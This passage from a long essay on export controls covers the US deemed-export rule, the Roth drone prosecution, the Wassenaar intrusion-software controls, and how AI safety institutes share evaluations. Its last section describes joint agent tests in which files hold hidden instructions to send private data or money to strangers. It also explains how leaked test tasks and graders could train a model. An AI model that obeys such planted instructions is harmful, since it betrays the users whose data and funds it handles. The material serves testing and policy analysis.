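BIS rejected 24 of more than 4,000 applications in five years. The rule may still have had an effect, since employers may not have applied for people they expected BIS to reject, and most approvals came with conditions. A licence might require a company to keep an employee away from defence contracts, for example, or to monitor how the employee used a powerful computer. But the inspector general found that BIS never visited licence holders to check whether they followed the conditions. BIS told the inspectors that it lacked the resources. A company could therefore ignore its conditions and keep receiving licences.

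Few organisations applied. Three companies submitted 54 percent of the applications that BIS had recently processed. The committee concluded that many companies and universities either did not know about the rule or had found ways to work without being subject to it.

By the time of the committee's report, the government had taken only one violation of the deemed-export rule to trial. In that 2004 case, a company had trained three Chinese nationals in controlled manufacturing technology without licences. Its main shareholder was a Chinese state-controlled firm, and the knowledge ended up in China. American counterintelligence officials believed that a significant amount of protected technology left the country every year through foreign nationals, but said that such transfers were virtually impossible to detect because no goods moved. To bring a case, investigators normally needed an insider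 who could tell them what the suspect had known, intended and had access to.

The rule may also have targeted the wrong people. It does not apply to American citizens, yet most of the export violations of all types that the committee knew about involved citizens. In 2006, the Defense Security Service broke down how foreign collectors tried to get American technology. It attributed 34 percent of the activity to simple requests for information, 32 percent to attempts to buy controlled technology, and only 1 percent to the use of foreign employees. I expect the last figure is too low, because a company notices a suspicious email more easily than an employee who remembers what he has read. Even so, ordinary export controls already covered the two largest channels.

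### Tighten the rule or shrink it

The inspector general recommended that BIS consider a person's country of birth as well as citizenship under the rule, because someone born in a country of concern could avoid scrutiny by acquiring another citizenship. The office also wanted any one of the six "use" activities to count as "use", because hardly anyone in a laboratory does all six. It was also troubled that BIS had approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranian and Iraqi nationals between fiscal years 2000 and 2003, despite a general policy of refusing exports to both countries. BIS relied on a 1997 legal opinion that the bans on exports to those countries did not cover their citizens elsewhere.

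These proposals caused "grave concern" among research universities, according to *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004), published that summer by COGR, an association of universities. In the example above, a single lesson in operating the machine could have required a licence. BIS asked for public comments in March 2005 and received 311. Many commenters argued that the changes would cover routine work by foreign students and employees. BIS dropped the changes in May 2006, reasoning that a person's chosen citizenship is a better guide to affiliation than their birthplace.

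The Deemed Export Advisory Committee then recommended replacing the system. Its members thought that an enemy could get most of the controlled knowledge from other countries even if the United States enforced its rules perfectly. The control list included police handcuffs and mass-market computers. When the government asked industry for a shorter list, the combined proposals exceeded 600 pages, because no company wanted to accept that its own technology was not critical. The committee proposed "high walls" around a few technologies of real military importance, such as parts of nuclear weapons work. Companies and universities that trained their staff, reported violations and accepted yearly audits could become "Trusted Entities" and share less sensitive technology internally without separate licences.

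The committee also worried about the effects of excluding foreign nationals. Non-citizens were earning two-thirds of the engineering doctorates at American universities, and a company that could not move its staff freely between laboratories could do the research abroad. In the committee's view, this indirectly harmed security, because the military increasingly depended on commercial technology and the United States could no longer develop all of it alone.

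The committee agreed with the inspector general that a person's latest citizenship was too crude a test. It wanted officials to consider where a person was born, where he had lived, and what he had done, to judge his probable loyalties. That would distinguish someone who left Iran as a baby from someone who grew up there and became British last year. It would also make a licence depend on a judgment that officials can easily get wrong, whereas citizenship can be checked quickly from a passport. NFTC (2008), a trade association, reported that twelve leading organisations had questioned whether the committee's recommendations were practical. In 2016 BIS wrote the latest-citizenship test into the regulations, although both reviews had criticised it.

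### Asking employees where they come from

To follow the rule, an employer has to know an employee's nationality. In the BIS FAQs, one question comes from an employer who understood that federal employment rules forbade asking about nationality. BIS answered that it normally gets this information from résumés and company background checks, and that its regulations do not govern hiring.

An employer who needs a deemed-export licence for a new employee faces a long form, weeks of waiting and limits on what the employee may see. The employer can avoid this by hiring an American instead, which the advisory committee called the simplest solution, though it added that there were not enough qualified Americans. But American law restricts discrimination by citizenship and national origin. The deemed-export rule exempts some foreign nationals, including refugees, and defines them by reference to the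 immigration law's section on discrimination in hiring. An employer who demands extra documents from every foreign-born applicant may therefore be burdening people to whom the export rule does not apply.

It is safer to identify the controlled files first and then ask about nationality only for jobs that require access to them. This works for a factory with one sensitive production line, but it is much harder for an organisation where almost everyone uses the same technology, as Anthropic's foreign employees found in June 2026.

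### Guidance that states may follow

Few other countries required licenses for such releases. In 2007 the advisory committee found that no other member of the multilateral export control groups had a deemed-export rule. Other countries relied mainly on visas, intelligence and the protection of commercial secrets, and some did not regulate intangible exports. A researcher who could not see a controlled file in an American laboratory might be able to learn the same thing in an allied country.

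The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2006 best practices were meant to make national controls on intangible transfers more alike. Under them, each state should define in law what counts as an intangible export and when it takes place. This is hard because a file might be exported when someone uploads it, when someone abroad gains access to it, or when that person reads it. States should also identify the companies, universities and individuals that hold controlled technology, explain the rules to them, and encourage them to appoint export control officers. After a transfer, the authorities should check exporters' records, monitor organisations they suspect, and penalise violations.

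The participating states agreed only to "support" these measures. The text sets no deadline, minimum penalty or number of inspections, and provides for no outside body to check what a government has done. Even the exchange of information about suspicious attempts to acquire technology is voluntary. One state can therefore train investigators and visit laboratories while another does little more than publish a handbook.

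A common regulation on intangible transfers already bound European Union states, but the Council of the EU reported that peer reviews had found continuing difficulties in applying it. Countries still needed guidance in July 2025, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls, endorsed a new document on intangible transfers. The document appears in the group's *Good Practices*.

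### Professor Roth's drone research

J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing research with foreign students. His work was for military drones, so prosecutors charged him under the Arms Export Control Act and the State Department's arms regulations, not under the Commerce Department's deemed-export rule.

The Sixth Circuit set out the facts in *United States v. Roth* (2011). In 2004 the US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company Roth partly owned, to develop plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to control an aircraft's flight. The contract for the project's second phase barred foreign nationals, and Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that export controls applied. He nevertheless proposed to work with two of his graduate students, an American and a Chinese citizen. They divided the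 work so that only the American would handle the controlled data, but the Chinese student eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. An Iranian student also had access to test equipment built for the project, and Roth wanted him to take over the Chinese student's role.

The university's export control officer told Roth that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase abroad. In May 2006 Roth flew to China to lecture, carrying one weekly report on paper and others on a flash drive. His laptop held a proposal for another military project, with an export control marking on all but one page. Nobody opened the electronic files on the trip, but Roth had the Chinese student send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address. According to Kidwell's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, the FBI and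 Air Force investigators opened a joint investigation that month.

A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 on one count of conspiracy, 15 of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and one of wire fraud. The court sentenced him to four years in prison, as Scientific American reported in *Tennessee physicist sentenced to 4 years for sharing drone plans*.

On appeal, Roth argued that the data were not yet military because the project would first test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft. The Sixth Circuit ruled that the arms regulations cover every stage of a project ultimately meant to produce a military drone. Roth also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the official list of munitions. The court required proof only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, and it upheld all the convictions in January 2011. Roth tried the same argument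 in a petition to the Supreme Court, and Export Law Blog described the outcome as "pretty much the end of the road" for him.

Prosecutors had evidence that is usually missing from deemed-export cases. The contract identified the controlled reports, Roth had signed an acknowledgement, and both his business partner and the export control officer had objected before he left for China. Only a few people worked on the project, so prosecutors could establish who had seen what. Controls on knowledge are strongest under these conditions, but in Roth's case they led to punishment without preventing the disclosure. The Chinese student had seen the weekly reports before the university removed him from the project.

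Private companies can often prevent disclosure better because they have their own reasons to keep secrets. Intel, Advanced Micro Devices and Qualcomm told the advisory committee that they protected their trade secrets in several layers, since a leak to a competitor could threaten their business. The export rule therefore covered files they already wanted to guard. Those who want to share a safety test or a repair lack this incentive to keep it secret.

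### When an encrypted file is not an export

The 2016 revision also dealt with controlled files in the cloud. A company may store a file on servers in several countries without showing it to anyone there, and an email between two Americans may cross a border on the way. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing such material is not an export if it meets these conditions:

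- The material is unclassified.
- It is encrypted before it leaves the sender's secure network and stays encrypted until it reaches the recipient's, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. Neither secure network may extend across a national border.
- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the material in a country on a list of American arms embargoes. In 2016 BIS also excluded storage in Russia. Data that merely pass through such a country on the internet do not count as stored there.

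The arms regulations now contain a similar provision, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Strong encryption, whose export the government tried to prevent throughout the 1990s, has become a way to comply with export law.

Despite the exemption, if releasing a controlled file to someone would require a licence, so does giving them the password while knowing that this will lead to an unlicensed release. BIS's first draft counted the transfer of a decryption key as an export. Some commenters feared that this would make the keys themselves controlled items, causing trouble for organisations that store and send keys separately from the data. BIS had not intended that, and it reworded the rule to cover passing on a key rather than the key itself.

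This made the rule easier to follow, because a company can keep a list of the people who have the key but usually can't tell which countries an email crossed. The list is useful for a drawing or a piece of source code that stays in one place, but much less useful once an engineer has understood the method and taken a job abroad.

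## Hacking tools under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 2013 to 2022

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added hacking tools to their common control lists. They wanted to keep companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, but their wording also covered much of the everyday work of defending computers. They agreed on a correction four years later.

The Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, had exposed repressive governments' use of commercial Western software to spy on dissidents (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to the Libyan government, and Privacy International, a British campaign group, pressed its own government to restrict such exports. Britain and France then negotiated two new entries for Wassenaar's control lists. One covers systems that monitor the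 internet traffic of a whole country or region. The other concerns "intrusion software", which breaks into individual computers and phones.

The drafters had in mind packages such as FinFisher and RCS, from the Italian company Hacking Team. According to Just Security, FinFisher's parent company marketed its product to secret police agencies and told them the product used weaknesses in software updates to install spyware without the target noticing.

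### What the 2013 text controlled

A program counts as intrusion software if it meets both parts of the Wassenaar definition:

1. Its makers specially designed or modified it to escape "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures" on a computer or other networked device.
2. It extracts or changes data, or it alters the normal course of another program so that instructions from outside can run.

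Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures include sandboxing, which keeps a program from affecting the rest of the machine, and randomizing a program's layout in memory so that an attacker can't predict where its parts are. The definition leaves out debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost devices. Even so, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) argue in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that it could apply to large parts of the security industry and computer science.

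The negotiators did not control intrusion software itself. They controlled two things around it:

- systems, equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software;
- the technology, meaning the know-how, for developing intrusion software.

With a product like FinFisher, the spyware on the victim's phone would therefore be free of controls, but the police would need a licensed supplier for the system that builds, sends and directs it. According to *Using International Export Controls to Bolster Cyber Defenses* (Lin and Trachtman, 2018), Britain had proposed this arrangement, which was meant to avoid burdening innocent research. Experts from the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to control large commercial surveillance systems, not the attack code that researchers use.

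The 2013 text controlled software by item, so the customer's reasons for wanting it did not affect whether it was listed.

### An exploit and a penetration test

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a program made by a company in Munich. To prove that the flaw is real, she writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Her exploit gets past the program's memory protection and makes the program open the computer's calculator app. Security researchers call this a proof of concept. It is harmless, but it defeats a protective countermeasure and runs instructions from outside, so it meets both parts of the definition.

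She can send the code to Munich, because intrusion software is not controlled. But the company also needs to understand how the exploit works, and her explanation counts as technology for developing intrusion software. If the United States had applied the 2013 text as written, she would have needed a licence to send it, and the flaw would have stayed unpatched while she waited. She could have avoided the licence only by publishing the explanation, which would have let any attacker read it too.

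The controls seem to have caught legitimate research through drafting habit. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* describes conversations in which officials suggested that they had never intended this. But Wassenaar entries normally cover the know-how behind an item as well as the item itself. That makes sense for a missile, because hardly anyone needs to know how to build one to be safe from it, whereas people who repair software flaws do need the know-how behind hacking tools.

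The other half of the control affected penetration testing. A bank in Singapore might hire an American company to break into its network and report the weaknesses. The tester's software prepares an exploit, delivers it to one of the bank's machines and communicates with the code running there. A police agency's spyware system takes the same steps. The difference is that the bank has agreed to the intrusion, which nobody can tell by inspecting the software.

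Just Security doubted that anyone could separate a hidden program from the tool that installs it. The controlled item might be a single line of code that installs a file, and that line looks much the same whether the file belongs to an auditor or to FinFisher. Lin and Trachtman consider controlling only complete attack platforms, much as a government might control a mobile missile launcher but not its tyres. They note that this fails if buyers can easily assemble a platform from uncontrolled parts. Software parts are usually easy to assemble, as Snuffle's 15 lines of code had shown two decades earlier.

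### The American proposal of 2015

The United States normally adopts Wassenaar changes within about a year. This time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried about the effect on defenders and asked for comments first, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The draft rule was still stricter than the Wassenaar text required. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It listed penetration-testing products as controlled items and counted "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Applicants would have had to provide parts of their source code if BIS asked.

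BIS also proposed to refuse licences by default for anything with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Testers need both capabilities to imitate a skilled attacker. BIS planned to look favourably on sales to most American subsidiaries and to some close allies. It also expected to issue broad licences, but companies would still have had to apply for them.

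Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that more than 260 comments had arrived by the deadline, "virtually all of them negative" (Wiggin and Dana, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). The final count was almost 300. Federal Register (2021) groups the complaints into three: the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, the licences would burden legitimate security work, and the technology control could cripple research.

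The other 2013 entry, on monitoring whole networks, drew far fewer comments. It covers only equipment that does everything on a list, including extracting the content of messages on a national or large regional network, searching that content for particular people, and mapping whom they know. A bank, for example, does not need such equipment to protect itself. Control by item caused less trouble here because few products outside the surveillance trade fitted the description.

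Joint comments published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) proposed keeping a narrower control on technology, applied only to transfers to government users or for military or police purposes. Other campaigners, in joint recommendations published by the think tank New America, called on BIS to adopt a provisional presumption of refusal, with exporters having to show that their products posed no significant risk to human rights or national security. Researchers worried about needing licences for harmless work, while human rights groups worried that officials would approve sales to torturers.

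More than a hundred members of Congress also objected, and the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would ask the other Wassenaar states to drop the control on intrusion technology altogether, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). Changes to the control lists need every member state's consent, and that December the American delegation failed to persuade the other 40 states to accept narrower language.

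### The exemption for repair

Katie Moussouris, who in 2026 would review the report on bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards, joined the American delegation as a technical expert. In CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*, she said that definitions took up 90 percent of the work. Countries differed on whether "technology" included source code. She argued for an exemption because defenders pass attackers' code to one another across borders during incidents like WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in 2017 and demanded ransom. If each exchange needed a licence, she said, the volume would overwhelm any licensing system.

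In December 2017 the Wassenaar states agreed on three main changes. They narrowed the entry for tools, replacing the words about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control". They excluded products that only deliver basic software updates. And they exempted technology from control when people exchange it for either of two purposes:

- *Vulnerability disclosure* means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people or organisations responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.
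- *Cyber incident response* means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people or organisations responsible for dealing with it.

The researcher in Boston could now send her explanation to Munich, unchanged, without a licence, but the control would still apply if she sent it to a spyware company to help it build a product. The list entry still describes an item, though whether it covers a particular transfer now depends on the transfer's purpose and the recipient's job.

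Moussouris called this "end-use decontrol" and acknowledged that arms control specialists dislike it because they think it is too easy to evade. An exporter can falsely claim to be helping with a repair, and a recipient who does repair the flaw can also use the information to attack unpatched machines. Requiring the recipient to be responsible for repairs limits the first problem, since an outsider can check whether a company makes the affected program, but it doesn't address the second. For example, a government's emergency response team is responsible for repairs but might pass what it learns to the same government's spies.

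The exemption also covered only technology. CyberSecPolitics (2018), a blog on security policy, objected that an exception to the technology control does not fix the control on software. A company could freely explain an attack to the bank in Singapore, but the tool it used to test the bank was still on the control list.

### The American rule of 2021

BIS published a new rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original amendment. It took effect in March 2022, and BIS revised it that May. For tools, the rule relies on a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. Whether an export qualifies depends mostly on who receives the tool. BIS sorts countries into groups, including Group E for embargoed countries and Group D for countries that raise various security concerns. Subgroup D:1 covers national security concerns and includes China, and D:5 covers countries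 under American arms embargoes.

| Recipient of a controlled intrusion tool | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in Group E | Yes |
| A Group D government, or someone acting for it | Yes, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private recipient in D:1 or D:5 | Yes, unless it is a financial company, insurer, medical institution or American subsidiary, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
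| A private recipient elsewhere in Group D | No |
| Anyone in the remaining countries | No |

Exporters can't use any of these ACE permissions if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool to affect information or computer systems without the permission of the owner or administrator. The penetration tester has a contract that shows the bank's permission. On a plain reading, a spyware company can't use ACE even to supply the police of a friendly country, because the people under surveillance have not agreed, so it has to apply for a licence.

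The rule is also less strict about foreign employees than the 2015 proposal was. A company can usually show a controlled tool's source code to a Chinese engineer in its American office without a licence, as long as the engineer is not acting for a government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* apply the rule to particular cases:

- A researcher privately sends an exploit and an explanation of it to a software company abroad so that the company can fix the flaw. She needs no licence for either.
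- A program finds weaknesses in a system but does not exploit them or extract data. It is not controlled.
- A tester in the United States runs the software on an American server to test a client abroad. This is not an export. Installing the software on the client's network could be one.
- A security specialist trains the defenders of a private company in a D:1 country, using controlled tools. This needs no licence until a few of that country's officials join the class.

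The scanner case shows that officials can separate some defensive software from offensive software. A scanner that only finds weaknesses is useful on its own, and officials can check whether it also exploits them. But defenders who use such a scanner lose a way to tell real weaknesses from false alarms, because it can't test a weakness by exploiting it.

An American expert may explain an attack to a government team in China so that it can repair its systems, because the technology exemption applies to every kind of recipient. The exception for tools does not cover that team, so the expert would need a licence to send a controlled tool with the explanation.

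How a tool is controlled still depends heavily on its technical classification. If a program is itself intrusion software and also commands other intrusion software, BIS classifies it as intrusion software, which this control does not cover, though military attack software may still fall under the arms regulations. Most commercial testing tools contain encryption, which puts them under the encryption rules instead. BIS explained in Federal Register (2022) that an exporter could have avoided the new condition on unauthorised use by adding encryption to a tool, so it wrote the same condition into the encryption exception.

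### Did the spyware sales stop?

There is little sign that the 2013 amendment stopped sales of surveillance tools to authoritarian governments. The European Union had added intrusion software to its control list by 2015, so the controls covered Hacking Team's exports from Italy. Hinck wrote in January 2018 that there were still revelations of European companies selling surveillance packages to Middle Eastern dictators, and he gave no example of a sale that the controls had prevented. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2016 that the human rights problem behind the controls had not yet been addressed.

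This evidence is suggestive but weak. A scandal that breaks in 2017 may concern a sale from 2012, and refused licences rarely make the news. According to Pyetranker, Wassenaar members tell one another about the dual-use exports they refuse only as totals, twice a year. Even governments therefore find it hard to know how many spyware sales the others have blocked.

The controls also left licensing decisions to governments that might want the sales to go ahead. If Hacking Team or FinFisher applied for a licence to supply a foreign police force, the Wassenaar lists did not oblige the government handling the application to refuse.

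NSO Group, another spyware company, is based in Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member. Israeli law adopts the Wassenaar lists automatically, so exporters there also needed permission. In early 2016 Israel tried to define intrusion software more rigorously, but a few months later it made its licence requirements much narrower and weaker, as Hinck reports. NSO's foreign sales depended on what the Israeli government would permit, regardless of what Wassenaar's 41 or 42 members had agreed.

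At least one seller, VUPEN, said that because of the amendment it would supply only approved agencies in approved countries, according to Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More*. VUPEN sold zero-day exploits to government agencies, including the NSA. The drafters had not meant to control exploits, so VUPEN read the text more strictly than they intended. The announcement shows that an unclear rule can discourage sales, though it doesn't show that VUPEN kept its promise.

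### Were the controls bound to fail?

Pyetranker predicted in 2015 that the amendment would probably be irrelevant. His first reason was the Arrangement's earlier attempt to control encryption. In 1998 its members agreed to restrict encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. A month later France announced that it would drop its controls on keys of up to 128 bits. Germany and Finland opposed any restrictions, and Switzerland became a centre for producing the software.

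He also thought the Arrangement was too weak to enforce anything. At a Senate hearing in 2000, John Holum of the State Department told Senator Joseph Lieberman that a member faced no sanctions for exporting a listed item in violation of the agreement. Members also do not have to respect one another's refusals. If one country denies a company permission to sell spyware to a foreign secret police force, a company in a second country may make the sale, and news of the refusal can alert it to the customer. Each government therefore has a reason to approve the sale before another does. Pyetranker added that software crosses borders too easily for officials to stop it.

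His point about undercutting is strong and fits what is known of the spyware trade. The comparison with encryption is less convincing. Millions of people had a use for encryption, and a free program served most of them well. A system like FinFisher had government customers, and according to Just Security such systems require a lot of labour and supporting software. A government can probably watch a few companies with police contracts more easily than everyone who might post a file online.

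Lin and Trachtman accept that export controls may not be able to address capabilities that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have developed themselves. They expect the controls to have more effect on countries with weaker skills, which have to buy what they can't build. But they also describe a weakest-link problem, in which the restriction yields no benefit unless every potential producer complies. That seems too pessimistic, because a police force that loses its preferred supplier may have to pay more for a worse product, and some of its targets may go unwatched while it finds a replacement.

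### What was left for researchers to worry about

The American exemptions removed the worst problem, since nobody needs a licence under the cyber rule to report a flaw privately to the company that can fix it. Bill Wright of the security company Symantec told CyberScoop in 2017 that the changes dealt with "some of the most egregious impacts" but left the basic definition of intrusion software far too broad. The definition he criticised is still in place.

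Researchers also share attack methods when there is no specific flaw to repair, such as when they discuss a new technique. The exemption covers this only if the recipient is responsible for a repair, and commenters asked BIS in 2021 to widen it. BIS refused, arguing that much of what they had described, such as warnings about attackers' tactics, was never controlled. Its FAQs add that researchers who intend to publish may qualify for the exemption for fundamental research. Specialists who privately exchange working methods and publish nothing would still have to consider whether they need a licence.

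Another commenter warned that companies would have to check whether foreign researchers had government ties before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because governments in Group D could otherwise obtain tools through people working on their behalf.

BIS expected the rule to produce 170 more licence applications a year and estimated their total cost at $2,520, based on about half an hour per form at $30 an hour. The estimate leaves out the time companies spend working out whether a tool is on the list and who their customers work for, including the many cases in which they conclude they don't need a licence. One commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, but nobody gave BIS a better one.

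It is also hard to say how much harm the original text did. The United States never brought the 2013 version into force, so most of the American comments were predictions. Moussouris said that uncertainty had already led researchers to censor themselves, even in the United States, and that the controls left incident responders exposed in countries that had adopted them. Her account makes it likely that the rule discouraged some useful work, but she gave CyberScoop no case in which a missing licence had delayed a repair.

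### Judging the recipient instead of the country

Lin and Trachtman proposed in 2018 that export controls should depend less on where recipients are and more on whether they can be trusted. Under their "verified end-user" system, private organisations would agree to keep intrusion tools confidential, and verified members could receive the tools across borders. A multinational company could hand an investigation from one office to the next around the clock without waiting weeks for a licence. The system could also help security companies in poorer countries, which may have skilled people but can't easily get the tools under rules based on destination.

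ACE is a small step in this direction. It lets banks, insurers and hospitals in China receive tools that other Chinese companies can't get without a licence. But these institutions qualify because of their line of business, and nobody verifies them individually.

Because a trustworthy company may have an untrustworthy government, the proposal would also require each state with authority over a verified company to promise to respect the company's duty of confidentiality and not to take the tools for itself. Such a promise might be believable from a government that seldom interferes with private firms and has courts that can stop it from doing so. It would be least believable from the governments that the controls are meant to stop from getting the tools, since they could order a company to hand over a copy and forbid it to tell anyone.

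## Evaluations and red-teaming methods shared between AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, mostly share methods for finding out whether a model is dangerous. These methods are less definite than a software flaw, which a researcher can report under the Wassenaar exemptions to someone able to repair it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as it is now called, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both countries belong to an international network set up in 2024. UK AISI (2026) lists the other eight members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. These governments share more secrets with some members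 than with others, and anyone outside the network can read what it publishes.

### What each part of an evaluation gives away

In a typical cybersecurity evaluation, the institute builds a small imitation network, leaves a known flaw in one of its servers, and hides a random string of characters, the "flag", in a file that only an intruder could read. The model gets a command line and an instruction to find the flag, and it passes if it submits the right string.

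| Part | What a rival developer gains | What a criminal gains |
|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the test | Some engineering time | Almost nothing |
| Tasks | Something to train on, and a picture of what the institute worries about | Practice exercises, or hints about which steps of a dangerous project matter |
| Answer key or grader | An automatic score for training | The answers, if the questions ask for dangerous knowledge |
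| Elicitation techniques | A model that performs better in everyday use | More help from a model he already has |
| Results | A comparison with competitors | A guide to the most useful model |

Which part of an evaluation is sensitive depends on its subject. In a cyber evaluation, the flag that a model must find in a simulated network is no use outside that network, so institutes don't need to keep it secret for long. If a biology evaluation asks how to rescue a failed virus culture, the answer key may be the most dangerous part of the evaluation.

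Results are usually the safest thing to publish, although a ranking of models by hacking skill helps a criminal choose one. An institute can avoid this by leaving out the models' names. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two models' behaviour for fraud and data leaks, and identifies the models only as A and B.

### How a test becomes a training exercise

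The main way to misuse an evaluation is to train on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever led to good scores. That takes a supply of tasks, a safe place to attempt them and an automatic score, all of which a well-built evaluation already contains. With the flag task, training would go like this:

1. The model attempts the task eight times. It finds the flag twice and fails six times.
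2. The grader gives each success 1 and each failure 0, so the average score is 2/8 = 0.25.
3. The developer subtracts the average from each score. A successful attempt now counts +0.75 and a failed one −0.25.
4. The training program adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these numbers. The steps in the successful attempts become more likely, and those in the failed attempts less likely.
5. The model tries again, on this task and on others.

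The grader contains only the flag, and the model works out how to break into the server by trial and error.

If the model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the average squared size of the numbers in step 3 is p(1 − p). This is 0.1875 in the example, peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails. A rival's model therefore learns nothing from a task that is far too hard for it. It can learn from the task once it starts to succeed occasionally, and a good elicitation technique can be enough to get it there. Partial credit has a similar effect. Institutes like to score the stages of a long task because this shows how close a model came, but stage scores also make training possible even when the model never reaches the end.

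To train a model on leaked evaluation tasks, a developer needs a lot of computing power and either the model's weights or a company that will train the model on request. A model trained on fifty tasks may memorise them, so a program that generates fresh variants is much more useful than the original fifty. Public hacking contests have offered capture-the-flag tasks for years, so a leaked set of cybersecurity tasks from an institute would probably add little. Withholding answers makes more of a difference in biology, where a computer cannot easily check whether a laboratory procedure works and answers written by experienced scientists are therefore scarce.

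### Inspect and the joint tests

UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. An Inspect test consists mainly of a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model should work on them, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Whoever writes a test supplies the tasks, so the institute could publish the software and keep its own sensitive tasks private. Inspect meets the separation condition easily, and officials can check that a release contains no dangerous questions. It does less well on conversion, because a developer can load it with hacking tasks and use the scores for training. But competent developers can write such software themselves, so keeping Inspect secret would have deprived the institutes of a common tool while denying rivals very little.

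The network tried out shared testing in three exercises. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI. The second compared models' safeguards across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that participants translated more than 6,000 prompts for it, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. The third exercise tested agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The network published its results in July 2025, and the full report followed in 2026.

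Singapore led the part of the third exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah and colleagues list 158 tasks, half on each subject. Of these, 148 came from public datasets, often with changes, and Kenya wrote the other ten. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, such as a forged passport. In others the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent failed if it obeyed the hidden instruction or refused the innocent request outright, so a model could not get a perfect score by refusing everything.

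The designers also made the tasks safe to run by simulating every tool, so an agent that tried to move money only got back an imitation of a bank's message. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and human annotators then graded it with the models' grades available to them. The report's "discrepancy rate" is the share of tasks on which a model and a human disagreed about pass or fail. This rate helps defenders decide whether to trust automatic grading, although annotators who have seen a model's grade may be more inclined to agree with it. It would also help someone training a model, since a grader that is often wrong rewards the wrong behaviour.

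The exercise shows that institutes can cooperate across borders while sharing little that is dangerous, though they did so mainly by choosing material that was already public. Seah and colleagues say the exercise focused more on learning how to test agents than on test results or model capabilities. UK AISI led a separate part on cybersecurity, for which the report examines the effects of prompt wording and of bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers on which the models worked. Such bugs can make a capable model look weak, so other institutes have good reason to want to know about them.

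Sharing the tasks did not give every participant the ability to run them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the documented roles of all ten members across the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from annotating answers to designing tasks and tools, but the records don't show it running a model. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but Adan and colleagues describe even the Office as carrying out a design that belonged to others.

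They add that this does not prove Kenya was unable to repeat the tests alone. But it points to a problem often missing from arguments about leaks. A country can receive the software, the questions and credit as a co-author, and still depend on someone else for computing power and access to models. Among twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues also studied, teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the resources it relied on never had more than partial independence.

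The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, although it remained a member. In December 2025 the group met in San Diego, dropped "Safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). CAISI hosted the meeting and later said, in a statement from its parent agency, NIST (2026), that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

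Since then the members have mostly shared methods. Guidance from the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES (2026), covers how to run and debug an evaluation and track its results, and includes a common vocabulary. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share research findings and work together on good practice, according to UK AISI. This material is easy to share because it is general. It also helps a careful rival measure its own models better, which is hard to object to if the rival is looking for dangers.

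### A test made safe to publish, and one kept back

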